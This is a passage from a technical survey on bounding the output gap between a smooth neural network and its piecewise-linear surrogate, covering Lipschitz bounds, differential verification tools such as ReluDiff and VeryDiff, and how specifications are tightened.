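Xu and Sivaranjani give the largest tanh slope on [a, b] as 1 − tanh²(m), where m is the smaller of |a| and |b|. This is correct only if the range excludes zero. On [−0.5, 2] the formula gives 0.786, but the slope at zero is 1, so a gap bound computed with it could be too small. For the sigmoid they use 1/4 on every range, which is always safe but looser than necessary when the range excludes zero. GELU's slope rises to 1.13 at √2 and then falls back towards 1, so the largest slope on a range may be at an end or at √2. The slope can also be negative, down to −0.13.

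Some methods use the smallest slope of each activation as well as the largest. *Efficiently Computing Local Lipschitz Constants of Neural Networks via Bound Propagation* (2022) bounds the derivative of the output with respect to each neuron, working backwards through the network. At each activation, it multiplies the derivative by whichever end of an interval [l, u] containing the slope gives the larger product, so a derivative that might be negative keeps its sign into the next step. The method was designed for ReLU networks, but it works for any activation whose slopes have known limits on the pre-activation range.

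### Better constants for the remaining layers

A sharper Lipschitz constant for a block of layers can replace the product of slopes and weights. To see why, replace the activations one layer at a time, starting with the first. Let h_i be the network with replacements in its first i layers and the original activations after that. Then h_0 is the smooth network, and after the last of N layers h_N is the surrogate. The networks h_(i−1) and h_i feed exactly the same numbers into the activations of layer i. Their outputs from that layer differ only by its neuron errors, and the same smooth layers then process both. If L_i is a Lipschitz constant of those remaining layers, this replacement changes the output by at most L_i·‖e_i‖, where ‖e_i‖ is the size of the layer's vector of errors. Adding up the replacements gives

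δ ≤ L_1·‖e_1‖ + L_2·‖e_2‖ + … + L_N·‖e_N‖.

If each L_i is a product of norms, the formula gives the norm bound again. But any proved value of L_i works, including one that accounts for several layers at once. Each L_i must also hold for the values the surrogate passes on, which can lie slightly outside the smooth network's ranges.

Xu and Sivaranjani compute constants of this kind for any run of consecutive layers. They start from a semidefinite program, an optimisation problem in which a matrix built from the weights and slope limits must stay positive definite. Solving it for the whole network at once becomes very slow as depth grows, so they split it into a sequence of small problems, one per layer, and the total time grows in proportion to the number of layers. At each layer, they compute a range for every neuron by taking its value at the centre of the input region, plus or minus the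 constant computed so far times the region's radius. This range determines the neuron's slope limits, which they use in the next small problem.

On the 30-layer network, their bounds fell by many orders of magnitude as the input region shrank, and for the smallest regions they came close to the derivative at the centre. The bound from the most accurate variant dropped sharply at a radius of 1/25. Leaky ReLU suits this approach because a neuron whose input is known to stay below zero has slope 0.01 instead of 1. A tanh neuron's slope is that small only when its input stays above about 3 or below about −3.

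They also tested a network that classifies handwritten digits, with three hidden layers of 128 neurons, trained to have small derivatives. They used the Lipschitz constant to prove that the network assigns the same digit to every image within some distance of the original. The average proved distance was 6.14 times as large with local constants as with the product of norms.

Local slopes sometimes help less. In *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification for Recurrent Neural Networks via Convex Relaxation*, Hamelbeck and Schiffer (2025) used known input limits to narrow the slopes in recurrent networks trained to predict levels in a system of connected tanks. This improved the bound only modestly. On short sequences, little improvement was possible because the bound without input limits was already only about 1% above the largest sensitivity they found by searching. On longer sequences, it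 was about 30% above. Comparing these results with Xu and Sivaranjani's suggests that local slopes help most when the inputs keep many neurons on flat parts of their activations.

### Sharing out a fixed number of segments

The sensitivities also show where extra segments would reduce the bound most. In the six-layer example, an error in the first layer adds 3,125 times as much to the bound as an equal error in the last layer, so giving every layer the same number of segments wastes segments on the later layers.

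Schwartz and colleagues treat the allocation as a knapsack problem. For each activation, they choose one entry from the dynamic program's table of segment counts and errors, minimizing the weighted sum of errors while keeping the total number of segments within the budget. They write this choice as an integer program and give it to a solver. In an earlier version of their paper, they instead minimized the total number of segments while keeping the gap bound below a given δ.

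They prove that the decision version of the problem is NP-complete. But the weighted sum is a valid bound for any allocation of segments, even a poor one, so the solver can stop early and return the best allocation it has found.

The chord formula gives a rule of thumb for dividing segments among neurons. If all activations have similar curves and ranges, the error with n equal segments is roughly C/n² for some constant C. For a fixed total number of segments, the weighted sum is then smallest when each neuron's number of segments is proportional to the cube root of its sensitivity. In the running example, the sensitivities are 1.5, 1.5, 1 and 0.5, so the rule divides 36 segments into 10, 10, 9 and 7 instead of nine each. This lowers the gap bound only from 0.086 to 0.081, because the sensitivities are so similar. In the six-layer example, with one neuron per layer, the first layer should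 get about 15 times as many segments as the last, which makes the bound 3.6 times smaller than with equal numbers.

### Results on Kolmogorov–Arnold networks

Schwartz and colleagues tested the method on Kolmogorov–Arnold networks, in which each activation is a learned curve instead of a fixed function such as tanh. Their benchmarks include mathematical functions with one to 100 inputs, a heat equation, weather forecasting, and knee-angle prediction for people with artificial limbs. The networks the solver could handle have 20 to 22,272 trainable parameters.

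The baseline gives every activation the same number of segments, and the optimised method redistributes the same total. In the main comparison the average was five segments per activation. The measure is the width of the proved output range, the upper limit minus the lower limit, for inputs within r of zero in every coordinate. These widths are not gap bounds: with the error variables in the mixed-integer program, each range already covers the smooth network. The sensitivities affect the results only through the allocation. A selection of the widths at r = 0.01:

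| Network | Parameters | Interval arithmetic | Equal segments | Optimised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bessel function | 20 | 1.046 | 1.046 | 1.046 |
| Spherical harmonic | 140 | 3.722 | 3.722 | 2.573 |
| Function of four variables | 260 | 6.485 | 5.705 | 5.373 |
| Function of 100 variables | 1,010 | 0.260 | 0.259 | 0.235 |
| Knee angle | 3,616 | 0.752 | 0.748 | 0.792 |
| Weather | 22,272 | 0.715 | 0.715 | 0.511 |

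The optimised allocation gave narrower ranges on ten of the thirteen networks, the same range on one and wider ranges on two. The weather network improved by 29%, while the knee-angle network got 6% worse. The two ranges probably widened because the allocation minimises the weighted sum, which uses worst-case slopes and discards signs, whereas the solver that computes the range keeps the signs, so the best allocation for the sum may not give the narrowest range. Schwartz and colleagues point out that the allocation needs only the relative sizes of the sensitivities, so it can still work well when all of them are much too large.

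Five segments per activation may be too few for these networks. With equal segments, the solver did no better than interval arithmetic on seven of the thirteen networks, to three decimal places. The widths also change little with the size of the input region. When r grows tenfold, to 0.1, the optimised width for the function of 100 variables rises only from 0.235 to 0.254. The true output range of a smooth function should grow roughly in proportion to such a small radius, so most of the proved width probably comes from the analysis rather than the network.

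The allocation seems to matter less with many more segments. The earlier version of the paper allowed up to 262 segments per activation on the smaller networks and 175 on the largest. The optimised method gave tighter ranges than equal segments in 59 of 65 cases, but the average range widths for each task differed by at most about 5%.

Finding the allocation took longer than verification on the smallest networks, but took a negligible share of the time on the three largest. It is needed only once per network, however many specifications are verified. The verification step limits how large a network the approach can handle. For the largest benchmark, a power-grid control network with 53,248 parameters and 186 outputs, verification exceeded the limit of 1,000 seconds per problem under both methods for all but the smallest numbers of segments.

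The reported ranges are proved only if each neuron error includes the correction for the points between grid points. Like any other neuron error, an omitted correction can be amplified before it reaches the output. At a neuron with sensitivity 100, omitting a correction of 0.0001 could move the output by 0.01.

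## Bounding the output gap by analysing both networks together

The Lipschitz bound of 0.09 for the running example is loose because it discards signs. Analysing the smooth network and the surrogate together can keep the signs, and also uses the fact that both networks receive the same input.

### Subtracting separate bounds

The simplest way to bound the output gap is to bound each network's output separately and subtract the ranges. If f's output lies in [l, u] and g's in [l′, u′], then f − g lies between l − u′ and u − l′. Any verifier that can handle both networks can compute the ranges.

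In the running example, interval arithmetic puts the second-layer pre-activations in [−1.928, 1.928], so each second-layer tanh lies within ±0.959 and y within about ±1.44. The output of the surrogate with nine equal chords has almost the same range. Subtracting one range from the other gives a gap bound of about 2.9, so the transfer rule would require the surrogate's output to stay below 1.2 − 2.9 = −1.7. The surrogate cannot meet this requirement because it returns 0 at x = (0, 0).

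Tightening the bounds on each network separately barely improves the bound on the gap between their outputs. The smooth network's true output range is −1.134 to 1.134, and the surrogate's is similar, so subtracting even the exact ranges would give a gap bound of about 2.3. The subtraction pairs the largest output of one network with the smallest output of the other, although these occur at different inputs.

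The same loss appears when Paulsen, Wang and Wang (2020), in *ReluDiff*, compare the lines 2.1x and 2x for x in [−1, 1]. Subtracting their output intervals gives [−4.1, 4.1], although the true difference, 0.1x, stays within ±0.1. Keeping x as a symbol until the end gives the right answer here. Once each line passes through a ReLU, however, the paper's symbolic analysis has to replace both outputs with plain intervals, and the difference widens again to [−2, 2.1].

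### A network that outputs the difference

A second approach joins the two networks into one whose output is the difference. Xiang and Shao (2022), in *Approximate Bisimulation Relations for Neural Networks*, give the construction layer by layer:

1. The first layer stacks the neurons of both networks, and all of them read the same input.
2. Each later layer also stacks the two networks' neurons, with zero weights between the two halves so that neither affects the other.
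3. If one network has fewer layers, extra layers copy its values forward unchanged until the other catches up.
4. A final layer subtracts one network's outputs from the other's.

The merged network's output provably equals the difference between the two networks' outputs for every input. In the running example, the merged network has two inputs, two layers of four neurons (two tanh neurons and two chord replacements in each), and a last step that subtracts the outputs. A bound of δ on the gap is then an ordinary specification that the merged network's output must stay between −δ and δ.

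If both networks were piecewise linear, a complete verifier could find the exact gap this way, given enough time. Because one half contains tanh, only an incomplete verifier can handle the combined network. It bounds each activation separately and so loses most of the relation between the two halves.

The first layer of the running example already shows how much precision is lost by bounding the two networks separately. On [−2, 2], tanh(z) and its nine-chord replacement both lie between the lines 0.582z − 0.2 and 0.582z + 0.2. Subtracting one enclosure from the other cancels the 0.582z terms but adds the offsets, so the analysis concludes only that the two neurons differ by at most 0.4. The true difference is below 0.02, but the separate enclosures do not capture how closely the two activations follow each other.

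Comparing a network with itself shows the weakness clearly, because the true difference is zero. Paulsen and colleagues gave such merged networks to two verifiers for single networks, DeepPoly and ReluVal. DeepPoly could not prove a small bound however long it ran, and ReluVal timed out after several hours. Their tool, ReluDiff, proved an arbitrarily small bound in less than a second.

They also analysed a small ReLU network and a copy with its weights rounded to whole numbers. Bounding each network's output separately and subtracting gave a range of [−25.76, 22.93] for the difference. Analysing the two as one merged network narrowed this only to [−21.36, 19.13], while ReluDiff's first pass gave [−0.53, 6.81].

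### Carrying the difference through the layers

ReluDiff introduced differential verification, which pairs each neuron with its counterpart in the other network and directly bounds the difference between them. The method starts at the input, where the difference is zero, and alternates between two kinds of step.

The first step passes the difference through the weighted sums. Let the networks have weights W₁ and W₂, constants b₁ and b₂, and previous-layer outputs y₁ and y₂, and let Δ = y₁ − y₂. Adding and subtracting W₁y₂ gives

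(W₁y₁ + b₁) − (W₂y₂ + b₂) = W₁Δ + (W₁ − W₂)y₂ + (b₁ − b₂).

The first term carries forward the difference from earlier layers, and the other two add the effect of any parameter changes at this layer. A surrogate has the same weights and constants as the smooth network, so only WΔ remains. This step is exact if the analysis retains enough information about how the entries of Δ vary together.

The second step passes the difference through a pair of activations. For a ReLU with pre-activation n in one network and n + Δ in the other, the new difference is ReLU(n + Δ) − ReLU(n), which equals Δ if both pre-activations are positive and zero if both are negative. When either can change sign, ReluDiff often has to use constant upper and lower limits. ReluDiff still proved 745 of 842 properties on networks for aircraft collision avoidance, digit recognition and activity recognition, while none of the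 other tools proved more than 413.

*NEURODIFF* (Paulsen and Wang, 2020) reduces the precision lost at neurons whose sign can change. ReLU(n + Δ) − ReLU(n) is a surface over n and Δ, which ReluDiff encloses between two horizontal planes. NeuroDiff tilts the planes, so the bounds still depend on Δ and later layers can use that dependence. It also gives some hidden neurons a new symbol that stands for their difference. If that difference reaches a later neuron along two paths with opposite signs, the symbol partly cancels. Too many symbols slow the analysis and can weaken the bounds, so the tool uses heuristics to choose which neurons get one.

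One small example in the paper shows how much each idea contributes. It compares a network with a rounded copy for two inputs in [−2, 2]:

| Method | Bounds on the difference |
|---|---|
| Separate symbolic bounds, subtracted | [−21.83, 21.12] |
| ReluDiff | [−3.11, 2.56] |
| Tilted planes | [−1.97, 1.42] |
| Tilted planes and new symbols | [−1.65, 1.18] |

Across 49 networks, NeuroDiff was up to 1,000 times as fast as ReluDiff and up to five times as accurate.

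### Pairs of smooth activations

Both tools rely on ReLU being piecewise linear. *DIFFRNN* (Mohammadinejad, Paulsen and colleagues, 2020) extends the idea to sigmoid and tanh, mainly for recurrent networks, which process a sequence one step at a time and feed their own state back in. The method requires bounds on σ(x + d) − σ(x), where σ is the activation function, x is the pre-activation in one network and d is the difference between the two networks' pre-activations.

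That is an optimisation over two variables, but the shape of the curves makes it easy. Since σ is increasing, the expression grows with d, so its maximum uses the largest d and its minimum the smallest. For a fixed positive d, the expression is largest at x = −d/2, where x and x + d are symmetric around the steepest point, and it falls on both sides. Over a range of x, the maximum is therefore at −d/2 if the range contains it and otherwise at the nearer end, while the minimum is at one of the ends. The different signs and positions give twelve cases, each with a formula, so the tool does not need to search when it runs.

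Suppose x lies in [1, 2] and d in [0, 1]. The largest value of tanh(x + d) − tanh(x) is tanh(2) − tanh(1) = 0.202, whereas multiplying the largest d by the steepest slope on the range, 0.42, gives a bound of 0.42. When the networks are close, the slope bound is nearly as tight as the exact maximum. For d up to 0.04, the exact maximum is 0.0163 and the slope bound is 0.0168, so the simpler slope bound is adequate if the surrogate is accurate.

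Long short-term memory networks, a common recurrent design, multiply activations together, which leaves too many variables to handle by checking a short list of cases. For these networks, the tool estimates the maximum and minimum with a numerical optimiser, then uses dReal to prove that they are valid bounds, loosening any bound that fails, much as LinSyn does.

The tests compared 30 networks with copies whose weights had been rounded from 32-bit to 16-bit numbers. On average, the paired analysis gave bounds 2.73 times as accurate as those of POPQORN, a verifier for single recurrent networks, and its reported running time was 60% lower. On a worked example, POPQORN bounded the output difference by [−1.91, 1.93] and the paired analysis by [−0.34, 0.54]. When the two networks were identical, POPQORN could not prove any bound below 2.0.

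DiffRNN compares two networks that have the same activations but different weights. A surrogate differs from the deployed network in its activations instead, so each step must also include the neuron error e. With that addition, the method gives a bound of 0.09 for the running example, no better than the Lipschitz bound, because it stores the difference at each neuron as a plain interval. Adding or subtracting two intervals of ±0.02 gives ±0.04. Pairing neurons across the networks does not by itself preserve how the errors of two neurons in the same layer combine.

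### Zonotopes for the difference

A zonotope preserves those combinations by representing each quantity as a constant plus a weighted sum of symbols, each between −1 and 1. Quantities that contain the same symbol vary together. If the first-layer differences are 0.02η₁ and 0.02η₂, their sum is 0.02η₁ + 0.02η₂ and their difference is 0.02η₁ − 0.02η₂. Adding the absolute values of the coefficients gives each a range of ±0.04, but any later combination of the two still accounts for the opposite signs of η₂.

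*Revisiting Differential Verification* (Teuber, Kern and colleagues, 2024) presents VeryDiff, a tool built on this representation. VeryDiff carries three zonotopes forward together, one for each network's values and one for the difference. It computes the effect of weighted sums on all three exactly. In a pair of ReLU neurons, each neuron may be always positive, always negative or undecided, which gives nine combinations. Six need no new approximation of the difference, and in the other three the tool adds a new symbol to cover the error.

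The paper measures the benefit by running VeryDiff with and without the zonotope for the difference. On one family of digit-recognition problems, the complete method proved about 15 times as many bounds. VeryDiff also proved more bounds than the strongest competing tool on each benchmark:

| Networks compared with pruned copies | Proved by VeryDiff | Proved by the best other tool | Median speedup |
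|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft collision avoidance | 150 | 121 (α,β-CROWN) | 15 |
| Handwritten digits | 352 | 175 (α,β-CROWN) | 517 |
| Aircraft, property as NeuroDiff checks it | 169 | 121 (NeuroDiff) | 43 |
| Digits, property as NeuroDiff checks it | 457 | 410 (NeuroDiff) | 4.5 |

The speedups cover only problems that both tools solved. The speedup of 517 may be too high, because α,β-CROWN, a general verifier descended from CROWN, spent 80% of its time refining bounds on individual neurons. α,β-CROWN was better at disproving false claims about the digit networks, finding 110 counterexamples to VeryDiff's 62. Teuber and colleagues attribute this to its stronger search for counterexamples. When a gap claim might be false, it makes sense to run such a search before attempting a proof.

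A tight bound on the difference does not help with every comparison. The zonotope for the difference made VeryDiff slower at proving that two classifiers always choose the same class. If the first network's top two scores are almost tied, even a tiny difference between the networks' outputs can change the chosen class, so a bound on that difference cannot rule out a change.

A bound on the output gap becomes useful when the first network must be confident. Classifiers usually convert their scores to probabilities with the softmax function. If one class has a probability of at least c, where c is at least 0.5, its score exceeds every other score by at least ln(c/(1 − c)). For c = 0.9, this lead is at least 2.2, so the second network must choose the same class if no score differs between the networks by more than 1.09. On particle-physics classifiers, VeryDiff proved 77 properties of this kind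 and α,β-CROWN proved 18. On the properties both proved, VeryDiff had a median speedup of 325 times.

The same method can compare two runs of a single network. Athavale, Teuber and colleagues (2026) use it in *Differential Zonotopes for Verifying Global Robustness of DNNs* to prove that small changes to any input in a large region leave a confident classification unchanged. The two runs use the same weights on different inputs, so the difference between them starts as the permitted change in the input instead of zero. Earlier work on this property handled networks with up to 15 ReLU neurons. The new tool, TwoSafe, handled a network with 500 and a deeper one with six layers of 50.

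Athavale and colleagues also explain why all three zonotopes must use the same symbols. If each had its own symbols, the bound on the difference would be no tighter than the one obtained by subtracting the two networks' ranges. They formalised the core of their soundness proof in Isabelle, a program that checks mathematical proofs. TwoSafe, like VeryDiff, supports only ReLU activations.

### A smooth activation against its replacement

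For a surrogate, the analysis needs a bound that covers two different activations, the smooth σ and its replacement σ̂. *Encrypted Neural Networks without Overflows* provides one by extending VeryDiff. Let z be the pre-activation in the smooth network, ẑ the one in the surrogate, and Δ = ẑ − z. As in the Lipschitz bound, the difference between the two outputs splits into the replacement's error at ẑ, which is at most e in size, and the change in σ between z and ẑ. That change equals s·Δ, where s is the slope of σ at some point between z and ẑ. If all the slopes of σ on an interval containing both pre-activations lie between m and M, then so does s. This bound uses both limits, whereas the Lipschitz bound uses only the largest possible |s|.

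A zonotope needs an upper and a lower bound that are parallel in Δ, so that one symbol can cover the space between them. Taking the average slope α = (m + M)/2 and letting D be the largest possible size of Δ gives

α·Δ − (M − m)·D/2 − e ≤ σ̂(ẑ) − σ(z) ≤ α·Δ + (M − m)·D/2 + e.

These bounds hold because s differs from α by at most (M − m)/2 and Δ is at most D in size. In the first layer Δ is zero, so only the error e remains.

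The theorem in the paper uses a different formula for the offset, which is too small when the range of Δ is not symmetric around zero. For Δ between −1 and 3 and slopes between 0 and 1, the theorem's upper bound at Δ = 3 is 2.5 before adding e, but an activation with slope 1 over the whole interval changes by 3. The inequality above gives 3 at that point. The two formulas agree when the range of Δ is symmetric around zero, as it is for the full region of the running example.

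The paper applies the split to polynomial replacements, but the argument requires only that σ̂ stay within e of σ. The slopes m and M are those of the smooth activation σ, so the corners of a piecewise-linear σ̂ do not affect the bound. The bound therefore holds for chords, for shifted segments that do not touch the curve, and for hard tanh.

As before, the error bound must hold on the surrogate's pre-activation range, and the slope limits must also cover z. When a stronger verifier has already computed pre-activation ranges for the surrogate, the extended tool keeps the tighter of the verifier's and the zonotope's limits at each end. Tighter ranges bring m and M closer together, which reduces the offset at every neuron.

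### The running example with its signs

The split gives a better bound for the running example without any software. Let d1 and d2 be the differences at a1 and a2, each at most 0.02 in size. The second-layer pre-activations then differ by d1 + d2 and d1 − d2. Call the two slopes s3 and s4, both between 0 and 1, and the replacements' own errors r3 and r4, both at most 0.02 in size. The output difference is

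s3·(d1 + d2) + r3 − 0.5·[s4·(d1 − d2) + r4].

Collecting the terms for each first-layer difference gives

(s3 − 0.5·s4)·d1 + (s3 + 0.5·s4)·d2 + r3 − 0.5·r4.

The absolute values of the first two coefficients add up to twice the larger of s3 and 0.5·s4, so their sum is at most 2. The first-layer errors therefore contribute at most 2 · 0.02 = 0.04, and the second-layer errors at most 0.02 + 0.01 = 0.03. This bounds the gap by 0.07, or 3.5e, compared with 4.5e from the Lipschitz method.

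All of the improvement comes from the first-layer errors, which contribute 0.06 to the Lipschitz bound and only 0.04 to this one.

With the tighter bound, the surrogate's output only has to stay below 1.13 instead of 1.11. The optimal nine-segment tanh is a more accurate replacement, with an error of about 0.0075, and its gap bound also falls, from 0.034 to 0.026. For the nine equal chords, no valid bound can be below 0.045, because the true gap is at least that large.

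A zonotope tool would report 0.08, between the two. With slopes anywhere from 0 to 1, the parallel bounds use α = 0.5 and an offset of 0.5 · 0.04 = 0.02 at each second-layer neuron. The calculation then runs as follows:

- The terms that still contain d1 and d2 are 0.5·(d1 + d2) − 0.25·(d1 − d2) = 0.25·d1 + 0.75·d2, which is at most 0.02.
- The offsets contribute 0.02 + 0.01 = 0.03.
- The replacements' own errors contribute another 0.03.

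The extra 0.01 appears because each offset has its own symbol, independent of d1 and d2, so the tool allows both offsets to reach their limits together. The hand calculation avoids this by leaving s3 and s4 as unknowns until the end. That works for two neurons, but checking every combination of extreme slopes would take 2^n cases for n neurons, while the zonotope needs only one pass through the network.

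### Splitting the input region

If the bound is still too large, the tool can divide the input region into smaller boxes and analyse each one separately, many of them in parallel. The largest bound from any box then holds for the whole region.

On the small box around the network's peak, with x1 in [0.9, 1] and x2 in [−0.9, −0.7], the slopes are at most 0.50 and 0.72, and the Lipschitz method gave a bound of 0.064. Keeping the signs as well reduces the first-layer contribution to 2 · 0.50 · 0.02 = 0.02 and the whole bound to 0.050. The zonotope's parallel bounds give 0.053, which is nearly as tight, because the slopes vary less and the offsets are smaller on such a small box.

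The first-layer neuron errors also shrink in this box, because the pre-activations lie in [0, 0.3] and [1.6, 1.9], where the nine-chord replacement is off by at most 0.009 and 0.0052 respectively. The second-layer ranges still include the points where the replacement has its largest error, 0.0173. Using these local errors reduces the gap bound on the box to about 0.033, less than half the 0.07 that holds for the full region.

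Choosing which input to split matters more as the number of inputs grows. Halving every input once produces four boxes in the running example, but 2^784 for an image with 784 pixels. Paulsen and colleagues therefore compute the gradients of both networks and split the input that most affects the difference between them. Splitting an input that strongly affects both outputs but hardly affects their difference would gain little. Before each split, ReluDiff also evaluates a fixed number of sample inputs and stops if any violates the claimed bound.

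Before splitting, VeryDiff likewise estimates which input has the most influence. It also drops the symbol of any input that is fixed, which saves time when only a few pixels may change. It splits only the inputs, not the phases of individual neurons, so Teuber and colleagues do not guarantee that it will eventually decide every problem. It still proved more bounds in their tests than the complete tools they compared it with.

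### How hard the exact question is

Two networks are ε-equivalent on a region if their outputs differ by less than ε at every input in it. Deciding whether two ReLU networks are ε-equivalent is coNP-complete. A false claim of equivalence has a short disproof that lists the phase of every neuron in both networks, leaving only a linear program to check. Nobody knows a comparably short proof for every true claim.

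Deciding ε-equivalence is at least as hard as verifying one network, because if the second network's weights are all zero, ε-equivalence means that the first network's output stays between −ε and ε. Teuber and colleagues prove that deciding whether two ReLU networks always choose the same class is also coNP-complete.

When one of the networks uses tanh or sigmoid, the exact question also involves the exponential function, so the coNP result does not cover it. The transfer needs only a valid upper bound on the gap, which one forward pass produces.

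### Networks that line up

The paired analysis needs a counterpart for every neuron. ReluDiff and NeuroDiff require two networks with the same layout that differ only in their weights. This still allows pruning, because removing a connection is the same as setting its weight to zero, and removing a neuron is the same as setting all its incoming weights to zero. VeryDiff requires the same number of layers and pads narrower layers with zeros. The merged network can handle different depths because its extra layers can copy values forward, but comparing neurons with these copies would not help a paired analysis.

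By construction, a surrogate has the same layout and weights as the smooth network, which is close to ideal for joint analysis. This advantage is easily lost with tools that accept only ReLU networks, because they often need each replacement activation written as a sum of ReLUs. For hard tanh, this turns one neuron into two and adds a further weighted sum, and the individual ReLUs have no counterparts in the smooth network. The gap analysis should therefore treat the whole replacement as one activation paired with one tanh, even if the exact solver later receives the expanded version.

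Retraining the surrogate after the replacement also weakens the match. The term (W₁ − W₂)y₂ is then no longer zero, so every layer adds a difference that depends on the neuron values themselves. The formulas still give a valid bound on the gap, but Teuber and colleagues found that the advantage of the paired analysis can shrink as the two networks' weights move further apart.

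## Tightening the specification by the output gap

Once the gap bound δ is proved, the next step is to shrink the safe set until every remaining output stays safe after any change of size up to δ. How much to remove depends on the shape of the safe set and the norm used to measure the gap.

### A linear limit

Many specifications put a limit d on a weighted sum of the outputs, c₁y₁ + … + cₘyₘ ≤ d. The margin is the most this sum can change when the outputs change by δ. It equals δ times the dual norm of the coefficients, which is the largest value of the weighted sum over all vectors of norm 1. The surrogate must keep the sum at or below d minus this margin.

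| What δ limits | Margin | Margin for 3y₁ − 4y₂ with δ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| The largest difference in any one output | δ times the sum of the absolute coefficients | 0.7 |
| The Euclidean length of the differences | δ times the Euclidean length of the coefficients | 0.5 |
| The sum of the absolute differences | δ times the largest absolute coefficient | 0.4 |

For a single output with coefficient 1, as in the running example, the margin is δ under all three norms.

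The theorem of Schwartz and colleagues gives each output its own gap bound δ_i, and the margin is the sum of the products |c_i|·δ_i. If y₁ can be off by 0.1 but y₂ only by 0.01, the margin for 3y₁ − 4y₂ falls from 0.7 to 0.34. Bounding the weighted sum directly often gives an even smaller margin, because the sum acts as one more layer with a single output, and an error that reaches both y₁ and y₂ can partly cancel.

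The limit may also depend on the input, as in y ≤ 2x₁ + 1. This leaves the margin unchanged, because both networks receive the same x₁.

### Polytopes and unions

If the safe set is a polytope, defined by several linear limits, each limit gets its own margin. Treating the limits separately is exact, because an output stays in the polytope after every change of size δ if and only if it stays within each limit after every such change. But the shrunken set can be empty. If y must lie between 0.5 and 0.6 and δ is 0.06, the surrogate's output would have to be at least 0.56 and at most 0.54.

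When the safe set is a union, shrinking each piece separately is sound but can be stricter than necessary. Suppose y is safe in [0, 1] and in [1, 2], and δ = 0.1. Shrinking each piece leaves [0.1, 0.9] and [1.1, 1.9], which excludes y = 1 even though every output within 0.1 of it is safe. It is better to enlarge the unsafe set by δ. Here that set grows from everything below 0 or above 2 to everything below 0.1 or above 1.9, which does not include y = 1. This form also suits verifiers that search for unsafe outputs.

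Enlarging an unsafe polytope by moving each facet outwards by the gap bound is sound, but can make the specification stricter than necessary near corners. Suppose an output is unsafe when y₁ and y₂ are both at most 0, and the Euclidean gap bound is 0.1. Moving both facets outwards by 0.1 makes (0.08, 0.08) unsafe, although it lies 0.113 from the nearest output in the original unsafe set.

### Classification

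A classifier chooses class t over class p when y_t − y_p is positive. This is a linear limit with coefficients 1 and −1, so if each score can move by δ, the difference can move by 2δ when one score falls and the other rises. The surrogate must therefore keep class t ahead of every other class by more than 2δ. *Exact and Asymptotically Complete Robust Verification of Neural Networks via Ising Solvers* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) proves this rule for a network and its pruned copy. With a Euclidean gap bound, the factor is √2 instead of 2.

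Bounding each score difference directly, instead of bounding the two scores separately, can reduce the margin considerably. Suppose a neuron in the last hidden layer is off by at most 0.02 and feeds two scores with weights 0.9 and 0.8. Its error can move the scores by up to 0.018 and 0.016, so separate bounds add 0.034 to the margin. But the error moves both scores in the same direction, so their difference changes by at most (0.9 − 0.8) · 0.02 = 0.002. A ten-class problem needs nine such difference bounds, one for each competing class.

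Some specifications require a minimum probability for class t instead of a lead. Under softmax, the odds of class t, its probability divided by one minus that probability, equal 1 over the sum of e^(y_j − y_t) for all other classes j. Each exponent differs by at most 2δ between the surrogate and the deployed network, so the odds differ by at most a factor of e^(2δ). With δ = 0.1, this factor is about 1.22. To guarantee a probability of 0.9 (odds of 9) for the deployed network, the surrogate must have odds of at least about 11, which is a probability of about 0.917.

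### Three verdicts

Let M_f and M_g be the largest outputs of the smooth network and the surrogate over the region. They differ by at most δ, because f(x) never exceeds M_g + δ, and at the input where g peaks, f is at least M_g − δ. For the requirement that f be at most d, there are three cases:

- If M_g ≤ d − δ, the smooth network meets the limit.
- If M_g > d + δ, the smooth network breaks the limit, and the input where g peaks is a counterexample.
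- If M_g lies between these values, the comparison leaves the property undecided.

A complete verifier for g can always determine which case applies with at most two queries. It is therefore complete for f only outside the undecided band, which is 2δ wide in terms of the surrogate's maximum. In terms of the smooth network's maximum, M_f, the band can be up to 4δ wide, because the surrogate's maximum may lie up to δ closer to the limit than M_f does. A verdict is therefore certain in advance only if M_f is at least 2δ below the limit or more than 2δ above it.

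The same cases exist for classification. Li and colleagues certify the original classifier as robust if the surrogate's smallest lead over the region is above 2δ, and prove that it is not robust if that lead is at most −2δ. Their rule also works with upper and lower bounds on this minimum, so the verifier need not find it exactly.

Proving the limit f ≤ d requires an upper bound on f − g, while refuting it requires a lower bound. Suppose an analysis proves that f − g lies between −0.01 and 0.04. Then g ≤ d − 0.04 proves the limit, and a single value of g above d + 0.01 refutes it. The undecided band is 0.05 wide, compared with 0.08 for a symmetric bound of 0.04. Separate bounds do not help in the running example, because reversing the signs of both inputs reverses the sign of each network's output, so the gap is equally large in both directions.

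A more accurate approximation narrows the band, but a network that exactly touches the limit stays inside the band however narrow it gets. Li and colleagues prove a similar result for a method that encloses each smooth activation between two step functions. The method gives a conclusive verdict once the steps are narrow enough, unless the smallest lead is exactly zero. They tested it on a sigmoid network for handwritten digits, with hidden layers of 64 and 32 neurons, using 100 images and nine sizes of input perturbation. As the number of steps per neuron rose from 2 to 64, the share of conclusive verdicts rose towards 100% for every perturbation size. A chord surrogate's band should shrink faster, because a chord's error is proportional to the square of its width, while a step function's error is proportional to the step's width.

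### Verdicts for the running example

The surrogate with nine equal chords reaches its maximum of about 1.124 near x = (1, −0.83), where the smooth network also peaks. Whether this proves that y is at most 1.2 depends on the gap bound:

| How the gap bound was obtained | δ | Limit for the surrogate | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lipschitz recursion with absolute weights | 0.09 | 1.11 | Undecided |
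| Zonotope for the difference | 0.08 | 1.12 | Undecided |
| Euclidean matrix norms | 0.0763 | 1.1237 | Undecided |
| Signs kept, slopes left as unknowns | 0.07 | 1.13 | Proved |

The Euclidean bound fails by only 0.0003, since the surrogate's maximum is 1.1240 to four decimals. Every row uses the same network and surrogate, so whether the proof succeeds depends only on the quality of the gap analysis.

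With δ = 0.07, the surrogate can be used to determine whether the smooth network satisfies any output limit outside the band from about 1.054 to 1.194. For example, the smooth network violates a limit of 1.0, because the surrogate's maximum output of 1.124 exceeds that limit by more than 0.07.

The proof for 1.2 could have failed, because the smooth network's maximum is only 0.066 below the limit and success is guaranteed only when that margin is at least 2δ, which is 0.14 here. The proof works because chords lie below tanh for positive inputs, which puts the surrogate's peak 0.010 lower than the smooth network's. With the optimal nine-segment replacement, δ is 0.026 and 2δ is 0.052, so the proof is guaranteed to succeed wherever the surrogate peaks.

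### Error variables instead of an output margin

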